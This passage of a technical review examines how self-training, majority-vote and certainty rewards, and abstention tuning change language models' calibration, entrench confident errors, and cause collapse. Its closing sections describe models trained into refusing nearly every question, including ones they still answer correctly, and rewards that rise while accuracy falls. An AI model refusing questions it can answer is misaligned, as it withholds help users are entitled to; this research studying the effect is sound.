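| Half the answers, two passes | 0.881 | 0.721 | −0.003 | 81.7% |
| One pass | 0.944 | 0.727 | −0.017 | 84.4% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.833 | 0.714 | −0.019 | 83.1% |
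| Entropy bonus | 0.858 | 0.715 | 0.000 | 83.1% |
| Focal loss | 0.969 | 0.742 | −0.132 | 90.8% |
| Two samples per question | 0.902 | 0.742 | −0.069 | 88.3% |
| Half reference answers | 1.313 | 0.720 | −0.190 | 88.1% |

All seven ended with an accuracy between 56.3% and 56.9%. Focal loss, two samples per question and reference answers moved confidence further from its calibrated starting point than the standard loop did, but toward underconfidence. Focal loss and two samples per question also improved the ranking. With three runs each, Sumit and colleagues cannot separate the effect of focal loss from the effect of training less.

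The drift doesn't follow the entropy closely. With two samples per question, entropy on the training questions fell by about a tenth each round, yet confidence on the test questions dropped. A model's confidence can apparently rise on the answers it trained on while falling elsewhere, so a calibration test on new questions could miss growing confidence in wrong answers from the training set.

Another test, closer to abstention training, kept only the more confident half of the answers. Drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half, and entropy fell faster (0.830 kept per round against 0.881). AUROC was no worse, at 0.725. Sumit and colleagues call this only a warning because they ran the test once, with one selection rule and without refusals as targets. Selecting by correctness seems to work differently. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on its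 own correct answers restored calibration that reinforcement learning had damaged.

### Resetting the temperature without labels

If self-training mainly changes how confident a model is overall, a single number per round should correct most of the change. Sumit and colleagues choose the temperature T_g for round g so that average entropy on the test questions matches that of the calibrated starting model:

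mean H(softmax(z_g / T_g)) = mean H(softmax(z_0 / T_0))

where z_g are the logits in round g and H is the entropy. The calculation needs the questions but not their answers. For the focal-loss model, the calibration error was 0.147 with the original temperature and 0.094 with the new one, close to the 0.091 from a temperature refitted on labels. Results for the other six versions were also within 0.010 of refitting. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers improved from 0.247 to 0.057. For the standard loop, the correction made no difference at this stage (0.090 both times).

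The method still needs labels once, to find T_0. It also can't remove a confident error. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.99 and "Canberra" 0.01, a temperature of 2 lowers "Sydney" to 0.91, which still leaves it as the model's top answer. The same temperature also lowers the confidence of right answers, so a rule that declines the least confident 40% of questions would decline mostly the same ones as before. The correction helps when the cut-off is fixed, such as declining whenever confidence is below 80%, because more answers would otherwise pass as training makes the model more confident.

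### Rounds of revision without new training

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports growing overconfidence, but the models' weights don't change from round to round. Llama-2-7B-chat and a version of Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer MMLU questions, then criticise and revise their own answers over several rounds. The study compares three methods: answering directly, writing out reasoning before answering, and fine-tuning beforehand on another study's dataset of self-corrections.

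Calibration error generally rose over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were right less often in the fifth round than in the first. Fine-tuning improved Llama-2's calibration relative to direct answering but gave the DeepSeek model one of its highest calibration errors. Llama-2's accuracy also fell over the rounds of direct answering. Calibration error rises when accuracy falls and confidence stays the same, so it can't be used to determine how much of the change came from greater confidence. Huang and colleagues report accuracy and calibration error but not AUROC, so it is unclear whether confidence became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

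These results are compatible with those of Sumit and colleagues because the two studies measure different processes. One changes the weights and removes the earlier answer from the context, while the other keeps the weights fixed and shows the model its earlier answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests whether a model is more confident in an answer when it appears as the model's own reply than when the user supplies it, which could explain the effect of showing a model its earlier answer. Gemma's tendency to accept its own errors more often than GPT-4o's, described earlier, would fit this explanation.

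Huang and colleagues also compared calibrating once before the rounds of self-improvement, once after them, and in every round. They used a small network that predicts a suitable temperature for each task. According to the abstract of *Beyond Accuracy*, calibrating in every round works best, but the paper's results and conclusion support a single calibration at the end. For Llama-2, calibrating at the start or in every round gave a higher calibration error than self-improvement alone. The advantage of calibrating last agrees with Sumit and colleagues' finding that the original temperature no longer fitted the versions that had drifted furthest.

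### When fine-tuning damages other facts

Confident errors could also spread if training on one answer changes the answers to other questions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage when the training answers were correct. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts that it consistently got right and 8,000 that it never got right. Accuracy on other facts that the model had known rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. There was no such fall when they trained only on known facts.

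A model can already produce its own answers, so training on them should resemble training on known facts more than training on new ones. This is consistent with the steady accuracy in Sumit and colleagues' loop and the small changes in error rate when Asaria and colleagues trained models on all of the models' own answers.

The damage also depends on how closely the new subjects resemble ones the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. With a million places whose names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers as names, it fell by at most four points. At 10,000 places, the fall shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and then 2.1 as the names became less like real ones.

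They explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has a vector k and each answer a vector u. After one training step on subject j with answer a, the score of answer y for another subject h changes by

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The second factor is large when the subjects are similar. The other subject's stored answer is lost when a competing answer overtakes it, which happens more easily if its lead was small.

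The first factor, u_a − ū, shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives answer a, as does the push from a hard pseudo-label. On this account, self-training with a loose cut-off should carry more risk of both spread and deepening than with a strict one. Kaplan and colleagues did not test this, because they never trained the model on its own wrong answers. They counted known facts that became errors, but did not measure whether existing errors became more probable.

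Their remedy, also called "self-distillation", penalizes the model for departing from the whole output distribution of an earlier copy of itself, rather than training it on its own answers. The earlier distribution works much like a soft pseudo-label. This reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 while the model still learned the new facts. Another remedy, updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also protected known facts, with accuracy at 93.1%, but almost entirely prevented new learning. Both remedies also reduced the loss on ordinary instruction data. Such a penalty could limit how much more confident the model becomes in its errors, but it would also preserve those errors.

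### Following individual answers

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) comes closest to following individual errors. It tracks each test question through ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, in translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. Across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence signal, fine-tuning made the signal worse at ranking answers by quality in 112 and better in 104. For Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension, confidence measured by mean log-probability rose while answer quality fell on 51% of the test questions, the highest such share in the study. Confidence fell while quality rose on 12%.

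In one example, a model correctly answers that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answers that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70. These confidences belong to different answers because *Confident in a Confidence Score* measures confidence in whatever the model currently answers. Its figures therefore do not distinguish old errors that became more probable from new errors that replaced right answers. The fine-tuning targets were also reference answers, not the model's own.

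Even correct targets may not remove a confident error easily. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that such errors tend to resist correction during fine-tuning. Training on greedy answers does not attempt the correction at all. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, defines a measure of where wrong targets fall:

δ = P(target wrong | model wrong) − P(target wrong | model right)

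When every target is the model's own greedy answer, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0, so δ takes its maximum value of 1.

Sumit and colleagues already have some of the data needed to test for deepening. They stored the option probabilities for the test questions at the start and end of the standard loop, so they could compare the probability of the original wrong answer at those two points for each of the 16 errors that began in the most confident fifth. Doing the same for the 3,000 training questions would require scoring the first-round answers under the final model.

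## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Fine-tuning on self-written answers gives a model fixed texts to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times at every step, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the average for that question. The score usually comes from checking the answer against a key, such as the final number in a maths problem. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Unsupervised RLVR computes the score from the model's own answers or probabilities, so the reward is recomputed as the model changes, whereas the label-free fine-tuning recipes use a frozen signal.

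### Agreement and certainty as rewards

A majority-vote reward gives one point to every answer that matches the most common answer in its group and nothing to the others. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital eight times, with five "Sydney" and three "Canberra". The average reward is 0.625, so each "Sydney" is 0.375 above average and each "Canberra" 0.625 below it. Training therefore makes "Sydney" more probable. A unanimous group has no effect on the update.

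Certainty rewards score each response separately, by how confident the model was while writing it. One such reward is the mean token log-probability, which Asaria and colleagues use as a filter to choose the questions a model should decline. Their filter doesn't change the model's confidence, whereas using the same measure as a reward trains the model to be more confident.

### Why the leading answer wins

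He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse an idealised training step. It maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's distribution has moved from the one at the start of the step. The best solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the majority answer has probability p, its new probability is

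p' = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If a model starts with "Sydney" at 0.6 and "Canberra" at 0.4, and β = 1, the first step multiplies 0.6 by 2.718 to get 1.63, and the new probability of "Sydney" is 1.63/(1.63 + 0.4) = 0.80. Two more steps raise it to 0.92 and then 0.97, while "Canberra" falls to 0.03. If the model had started with "Canberra" at 0.6, the same three steps would have raised the correct answer to 0.97.

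One step of real training covers only part of this distance. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. If each step covered the whole distance, the probability left for other answers would eventually be multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step, which is 0.37 at β = 1.

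To check this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. For each problem, the same answer stayed the most common throughout, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. When no answer has more than 15% of the probability, the entropy over answers is at least 1.9, so the model would have declined these problems before training under most of the cut-offs that Tjandra and colleagues tried. After training, it would have answered them under every cut-off, because rewarding agreement had removed the uncertainty that an abstention rule depends on.

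Assuming a stable majority is less safe with few samples. With "Sydney" at 0.6 and "Canberra" at 0.4, a vote among three samples picks "Sydney" 65% of the time, and a vote among nine picks it 73% of the time. For questions with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates error from chance variation in the vote, which shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, from error due to the model's preference for a wrong answer, which remains. More samples can also do harm. In He and colleagues' runs, models with 32 samples per question collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while those with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data.

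The formula's KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it measures drift from the start of each step, so the drift accumulates. If the penalty always referred to the original model, the probability of "Sydney" would stop at 0.80 when β = 1. He and colleagues tested a penalty with a weight of only 0.005, at which the formula gives the majority answer almost all the probability even with a fixed reference. In their experiment, the penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps.

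### Early gains and later decline

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with an answer key. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They report the same rise and fall for all five rewards they tried, although the models failed in different ways.

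| Reward | What scores highly | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | the group's most common answer | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | next-token probabilities far from uniform | slow decline |
| Mean token log-probability | responses made of probable tokens | repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | low entropy at each token | repetitive text |
| Probability of the whole response | a high product of token probabilities | very short responses |

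The last two kinds of failure follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of a hundred tokens has a probability of 0.00003, so rewarding the product of the token probabilities favours short responses. Rewarding an average over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can raise the average by repeating tokens that are easy to predict.

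He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Even when they combined the most stable settings, majority-vote training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They call eventual collapse inevitable, but their runs don't establish that. Training on self-certainty produced little gain but didn't collapse, whatever the number of samples. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, more than 80% of the majority-vote rewards matched the true rewards throughout the run. Larger size didn't prevent collapse, since Qwen3-4B collapsed earlier than Qwen3-1.7B.

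Some of the growing confidence would also occur with correct labels. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key and found that the mean log-probability rose for both right and wrong responses. The gap between the two narrowed, which makes log-probability a worse way to tell right responses from wrong ones. A bonus for higher entropy reduced both the rise and the narrowing. However, He and colleagues found that entropy fell faster with the majority-vote reward than with an answer key.

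### One problem at a time

Averages over a benchmark can't show whether training corrected errors or only strengthened existing preferences. He et al. therefore took 25 random problems from the MATH benchmark and trained a separate copy of the model on each for 100 passes, with mean token log-probability as the reward. In 22 of the 25 cases, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model's confidence in it grew. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

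The exceptions depended on which sampled response earned the highest reward. On the two problems where the model improved, its greedy answer was wrong but its most confident sample was usually right, so training moved the model toward the right answer. On the problem where it got worse, the most confident sample alternated between right and wrong.

This is more direct evidence of deepening than the self-training studies, because it follows the same problems from start to finish. However, the setting was extreme, since each model saw one problem a hundred times with nothing else in the batch to counteract the effect.

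### Wrong labels that still improve other answers

Training on errors can also help with other problems. He and colleagues picked six problems for which the most confident sample was mostly wrong and trained a model on each one. Although the rewards kept favouring wrong answers on the training problems, the models' answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. The answers to these two had also become correct when the model trained on them alone, so they were not a random choice, and the model already tended to be most confident in their right answers. The result shows that sharpening can transfer between problems, but not how often this helps.

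A larger test used 32 problems for which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, none of the training labels was correct and agreement was still increasing, but accuracy on two of the competition sets had risen. Training therefore entrenched the errors on these 32 problems, with no sign that it caused errors on others.

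Training was stable with sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more, although every run used 600 steps and 32 problems per batch. The results at 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

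Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why a wrong label may do so little damage. Each update sums the gradients from a whole batch of problems, and at ordinary batch sizes a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. They examined 76 problems in one batch where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong. The majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the other problems in the batch pushed the model in a useful direction.

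On this account, the effect of the errors depends on whether they share a direction. The sum of 100 gradients of equal size is 100 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about ten times as long if their directions are unrelated. Correct labels in mathematics produce gradients with a common component, presumably because the problems draw on the same skills, while errors specific to each problem mostly cancel. Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping labels. Flipping up to 30% at random made the update smaller but did not change its direction. The direction changed substantially when they flipped the same share by one rule for every problem, targeting the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

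They expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions and on problems repeated in training until errors accumulate. Even in their own runs, models trained with an answer key ended up doing better on new problems than models trained by majority vote.

### Removing the wrong labels

Wrong labels seem to cause the collapse, even if a single update is nearly harmless. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on true labels, on majority-vote labels, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones given zero weight. Models trained on all the majority-vote labels improved and then deteriorated quickly, but removing the wrong labels made training stable. This held for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and for Phi-4-mini, both on maths and on logic puzzles about who is lying.

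This is causal evidence, because the researchers masked the wrong labels and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. But the masked runs also trained on fewer and probably easier problems, which could also explain the result. A run that dropped an equal number of correctly labelled problems would rule out that explanation. The order of events still supports the main interpretation. The accuracy of the majority-vote labels was already falling before the model's test accuracy dropped sharply, as one would expect if errors produce worse labels and those labels produce more errors.

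The results are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues, because a wrong label can have a negligible effect on one update while a small component that many wrong labels share builds up over hundreds of updates. The mask can't be a label-free remedy because it requires an answer key for every problem. Wang, Lu and colleagues use it only for diagnosis, and then study buying labels for selected problems.

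### When every question gets the same answer

In some runs, rewarding a model for agreeing with itself spreads its errors. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked the final answers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base during majority-vote training on maths. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly everything, although 1 was the right answer to only about 2.4% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 because the model's answers were unanimous. The collapse did not occur when training left out the gradient on the final-answer tokens.

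Sharpening each problem separately can't explain this, because different problems would keep different answers. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. The model begins with one problem that has two possible answers, + and −. Let p be the probability of + and z its logit. With three samples per step, majority-vote training changes z on average in proportion to

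F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This push is zero at p = 0.5, strongest at p = 0.79, and close to zero again near certainty. It has nearly the same shape as the push from entropy minimization.

Now let N problems share a parameter v that makes + more probable everywhere, like a general bias toward one answer. Problem i has the logit z_i = u_i + λv, where u_i belongs to that problem alone and λ is the strength of the sharing. The average change per step is then

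change in z_i ∝ F(z_i)/N + λ² × (average of F over all problems)

Each problem's own parameter gets 1/N of the training signal, whereas the shared parameter v gets a contribution from every problem. Suppose half the problems lean toward + with a logit of 0.5 and half toward − with a logit of −0.5, so their pushes on v cancel. If every logit then happens to rise by 0.1, the logits become 0.6 and −0.4, and the pushes become 0.067 and −0.047. The average push is now 0.010, which moves v further toward + and unbalances the pushes even more.

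Training counteracts such a shift on problems where the model is confident. If the logits are 2 and −2, the same nudge produces pushes of 0.076 and −0.084. Their average is negative, so v moves back. The boundary is at a logit of 1.32, where the preferred answer has a probability of 79%. Training amplifies a common shift on problems where the model is less confident than this and suppresses it where the model is more confident.

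### A race that more data can lose

The outcome depends on which happens first. Sharpening makes each problem more confident and eventually carries it past the 79% boundary, where a common shift can no longer grow. Until then, the shift keeps growing and may become large enough to overturn the problems that lean the other way. Adding problems slows the sharpening of each one but not the growth of the shift. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

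N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F(a)))

where δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, a is the starting logit and F* = 0.096 is the largest value of F. With a = 0.5, the logarithm in the denominator is 0.51. Simulations put the numerator at about 2.6, so λ = 0.1 gives a critical number of about 510. Fitting the simulations at that setting directly gives 536. Above this number, accuracy in the simulations fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance for two balanced answers, while the reward rose to 0.999.

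The figure depends on the choice of λ, although it seems to match the threshold between 128 and 512 that He and colleagues found. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60. Ding did not measure λ in a pretrained language model, so the theory explains why a threshold exists but does not predict where it lies for such a model.

Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network read six digits and judged whether the first three added up to more than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with labels, until it got between 82% and 92% right, then switched to majority-vote rewards. In the ordinary network, collapse became more common as the number of training problems grew. For one version, it occurred in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more.

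Another version ran the network on the digits, ran it again with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other. The subtraction cancels anything added equally to every output, so the network can't shift all its answers in one direction. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 runs collapsed when Ding added a strong shared bias to the output. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes this kind of collapse, at least in a small network with two answers.

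The theory was much less accurate at predicting individual outcomes. Predictions from measurements of the network before training, about whether most runs would collapse, were right for 71% of the tested combinations of network and training-set size, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. The theory predicted that one confident network would be stable, because almost none of its problems started in the unstable range, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The theory assumes that the connections between problems stay fixed, but training changed them considerably in some networks.

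### Varied answers at chance accuracy

An obvious remedy is to reward variety across problems while still rewarding agreement within each one. Arazo and colleagues used such a penalty to keep their image classifiers from putting every picture in one class. Ding's version, a marginal-entropy bonus, averages the answer distribution over a batch and adds the entropy of that average. If half the answers are + and half are −, this entropy is highest and the bonus has no effect. When all the problems shift toward +, the bonus pushes them back. According to the theory, a weight of one half is always enough to prevent the common shift from growing.

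The bonus kept the answers balanced in the Transformer as well. Seven of eight runs collapsed without it, and none of 24 did with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more. But accuracy in those 24 runs still fell to about chance. Their final answers were confident and split roughly evenly between the two kinds, but were almost unrelated to the sums of the digits.

The bonus fails because an ordinary network has many shared directions. Some make + more likely on one group of inputs and − more likely on another group of similar size. Moving along such a direction leaves the overall balance between + and − unchanged, so the bonus doesn't counteract it, and majority voting can amplify it just as it amplifies a common shift. The network then ends up with an arbitrary rule that divides the inputs evenly between + and −. Ding concludes that a full remedy would have to damp every shared direction that doesn't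 match the model's current predictions. Even that would preserve only the model's initial predictions, including the wrong ones.

### From mathematics to factual questions

The evidence on collapse comes from mathematics, logic puzzles and a digit task, where answers are easy to compare. None of these experiments trained a model to abstain on factual questions. An and Xu's abstention reward comes closest, but it also relies on an answer key. The sharpening formula should carry over to factual questions, because it doesn't depend on the kind of question. The effects of one question on another are less certain to carry over.

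Factual questions probably benefit less than maths problems from the other questions in a batch. Maths problems share methods, so correct labels on most of them can improve the answer to one with a wrong label, but unrelated facts have no such methods in common. Confident factual errors may also have more in common than arithmetic errors, since many come from misconceptions or from associations between familiar names. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail under these conditions.

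A model seems less likely to collapse onto a single answer with factual questions than with maths problems, because the number 1 is a possible answer to almost any maths problem, while "Sydney" fits few questions. The risk would be higher with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, because the same few answers fit all of them.

Frozen labels should also weaken the loop that Ding describes, in which a common shift grows because the vote follows the model's changing preferences. If each problem keeps its original label, the size of the push toward that label is 1 minus the label's current probability. After the same nudge of 0.1, the problems at 0.6 and −0.4 receive pushes of 0.35 and −0.40. The average is negative, so the shared parameter moves back. A frozen wrong label would still deepen the error on its own problem, but it would not reinforce a shift of all the answers in one direction.

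Freezing the labels is not a complete safeguard. In one experiment, He and colleagues sampled answers to 1,024 problems once, computed the majority-vote rewards, and made 1,024 updates without refreshing them. Agreement with the frozen votes reached 100%, and accuracy on all three competition sets fell to zero. That many updates from one round of samples is extreme, and a few passes of ordinary fine-tuning may do much less damage. No comparable experiment has measured how the damage grows with the number of passes when the frozen labels are short factual answers.

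## Does the feedback loop also arise when the label is "I don't know"?

Abstention tuning gives each training question a pseudo-label for whether to answer or decline. Questions marked "answer" also get a second pseudo-label, the text of the answer. The three label-free recipes described earlier assign these labels once and train for a single round. The effects of repeated rounds therefore have to be derived from the recipes' rules, with some support from experiments on related methods.

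### Two labels in one loss

Let g be the probability that the model answers a question at all, and p the probability that it gives the target answer if it does. Leaving aside the exact wording of the refusal, the fine-tuning loss for one question is

−ln g − ln p if the label is "answer"
−ln(1 − g) if the label is "decline"

An "answer" label raises the model's tendency to answer by an amount proportional to 1 − g, and raises the target answer's lead by an amount proportional to 1 − p. A "decline" label lowers the tendency to answer by an amount proportional to g and has no direct effect on p. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division between decision and content to analyse reinforcement learning.

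An ordinary model answers nearly everything, so g starts close to 1. At g = 0.99, each "decline" label pushes with a strength of 0.99 and each "answer" label with only 0.01. The first updates therefore mostly teach the model to decline, and the "answer" labels have little effect until the model starts declining questions labeled "answer".

The table applies one round with a frozen signal to the 100 invented questions from the start.

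| Questions | Decision label | Answer text | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 confident and right | answer (correct) | right | the right answer becomes more probable |
| 10 confident and wrong | answer (mistaken) | wrong | the wrong answer becomes more probable |
| 12 unsure and right | decline (mistaken) | none | a refusal replaces a right answer |
| 28 unsure and wrong | decline (correct) | none | a refusal replaces a wrong answer |

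A single frozen round has no feedback loop, because nothing the model learns can change its labels. The round preserves the ten confident errors and may make the model more confident in them, though only slightly where p is already near 1. It also doesn't correct the 28 wrong answers that the refusals replace. If a user insisted on an answer, the model would probably make much the same guess as before.

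Frozen labels can also go out of date. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the exam questions it answered most accurately and with most certainty. Among questions where the model had originally given the right option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. An "I don't know" label from before training would no longer suit some of these questions, and Zhu and colleagues blame such labels for part of the needless refusal that abstention tuning causes. The 69% includes any rise, however small, so we can't tell from it how many answers became right. Zhu and colleagues used an answer key, but labels from an uncertainty signal should go out of date in the same way.

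Recomputing the labels after each round would keep them current, but it would also let changes in the model affect its next labels. Researchers would then have to decide how to handle the tuned model's refusals, and the two obvious choices fail in opposite ways.

### Remeasuring with refusals forbidden

Suppose the researcher makes the model answer every question during sampling, so that the entropy still measures how much its answers vary. On one question, ten samples fall into groups of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The semantic entropy is 1.50, and with a cut-off of 0.75 the model learns to decline. In the self-training loop that Sumit and colleagues ran, the model kept on average 0.795 of its entropy per round. At that rate, the question's entropy would change as follows:

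| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.50 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 0.754 | 0.60 |
| Next label | decline | decline | decline | decline | answer |

After the fourth round, the samples are about as varied as a 70/30 split between two answers. The label changes, the model stops abstaining, and further training makes it repeat whichever answer is now most common, even though it has learned nothing new about the question. In general, if SE₀ is the starting entropy, τ the cut-off and κ the share of entropy kept per round, a question's entropy falls below the cut-off when the number of rounds exceeds ln(τ/SE₀)/ln κ, which is 3.02 here.

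The model was wrong on 28 of the 40 questions it declined, so it would answer most of the questions that cross incorrectly. If ten cross and the model gets the same proportion wrong, it makes seven new errors in addition to the ten old ones. Coverage rises from 60% to 70%, and the error rate among answers rises from 17% to 24%. This is spread in the sense used earlier, because questions the model used to be unsure about enter the blind spot. The estimate of seven new errors is somewhat high, since the first questions to cross would be those with the lowest entropy, which the model probably gets right more often.

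The rate of 0.795 comes from ordinary self-training and may not apply here. It describes the entropy of individual tokens, not of meanings. Sumit and colleagues also trained the model on its own answer to every question, whereas abstention tuning trains it on refusals for the questions it declines. The answers it would otherwise give to those questions could become more uniform only as a side effect of training on other questions. With a single pass per round, Sumit and colleagues measured a rate of 0.944. At that rate, the question would cross the threshold only after the thirteenth round.

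Individual questions would also differ from the average, and some might never cross the threshold. *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training* (2024) concludes from a simplified mathematical model and experiments that self-training usually lowers entropy overall, but not for every example.

Choosing which questions to decline by rank, for example always the least confident 40%, avoids the drift as long as the ranking holds. If every entropy shrinks by the same factor, the order and the labels stay the same. R-Tuning-U and the signal-gated tuning of Asaria and colleagues both use rank, while Tjandra and colleagues use a fixed entropy cut-off.

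In Sumit and colleagues' loop, the ranking mostly held, with AUROC barely changing over five rounds. But average precision, which gives the most weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the drop in each of the three runs was larger than chance would explain. Ranking also fails when questions tie. If 70 of the 100 questions reach an entropy of zero and the rule keeps 60, it has no basis for choosing among the 70. Log-probabilities are finer-grained, but rounding can make them tie too. Even before self-training, the model gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of 600 test questions, so Sumit and colleagues had to rank them by unrounded log-probabilities.

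### Counting refusals as answers

If the researcher instead samples the tuned model as it is, many of the replies will be refusals. Suppose all ten samples for a question are "I don't know the answer". They have the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is zero, which counts as complete confidence under the rule. The model's own low-temperature reply is therefore kept as the target, which is "I don't know the answer".

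The refusal label is hard to change. If eight samples are refusals and the other two are answers that differ from each other, the entropy is 0.64, which is below the cut-off of 0.75, so the target is the model's most common reply, a refusal. If only six are refusals and the other four are all different answers, the entropy is 1.23, which is above the cut-off, so the rule treats the model as uncertain and again assigns a refusal. The label changes only when one answer replaces the refusals in most samples, and each round of training makes that less likely. The model then keeps abstaining, even on the twelve questions it could have answered correctly.

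The two choices affect the four groups of questions differently when the cut-off is a fixed entropy.

| Questions | Refusals forbidden when remeasuring | Refusals counted as answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | still answered, with growing confidence | still answered, with growing confidence |
| Confident and wrong | error preserved and probably deepened | error preserved and probably deepened |
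| Unsure and right | declined until the entropy crosses the cut-off | declined indefinitely |
| Unsure and wrong | declined, then a confident error after crossing | declined indefinitely |

Choosing which questions to decline by rank makes lock-in worse. Suppose the rule gives the "decline" label in each round to the 40 questions out of 100 with the lowest mean log-probability. After the first round, the model answers 60 questions and refuses 40, using the same short sentence each time. If it has learned that sentence so well that every refusal has a higher log-probability than any answer, the next 40 "decline" labels all go to questions it was still answering, which leaves 20. After the third round the model would refuse every question, even though the rule protects against falling entropy.

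This depends on refusals looking confident, and some published evidence suggests they do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals are high-confidence text, and that token probabilities can't separate them from confident inventions. This finding is based partly on the highest-scoring examples of each kind, so it may overstate how confident a typical refusal is. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, similarly found that invented references had lower entropy than real ones, apparently because the model can produce the citation format fluently without retrieving any details. A fixed refusal sentence is more formulaic than a citation, and abstention tuning trains the model on it directly.

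### Collapse into refusing everything

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain on nearly every question, even with an answer key. Che and colleagues studied the reward discussed at the start, in which a wrong answer loses λ points. Suppose λ is 4.5 and a model gets 90% right on half of its questions and 20% right on the other half. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer only the easy half. But if both kinds of question share the parameters that control refusal, the large losses on the hard questions also make the model less likely to answer the easy ones.

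As the model approaches total refusal, the force that should bring it back disappears. For a question on which the model is right with probability q, the push on its tendency to answer is

g(1 − g) × [(1 + λ)q − λ]

The bracket is the average score for answering. The factor g(1 − g) appears because the model learns about answering only when it answers. It falls from 0.25 at g = 0.5 to about 0.0001 at g = 0.0001. Che and colleagues prove that the usual KL penalty, meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour, has the same factor and so weakens at the same time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, which looks like progress.

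The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard factual questions on which answering everything would lose points. The model had to choose between answering and refusing in the first token of each reply. On 500 new questions that the model answered well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had learned to refuse questions it could still answer. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

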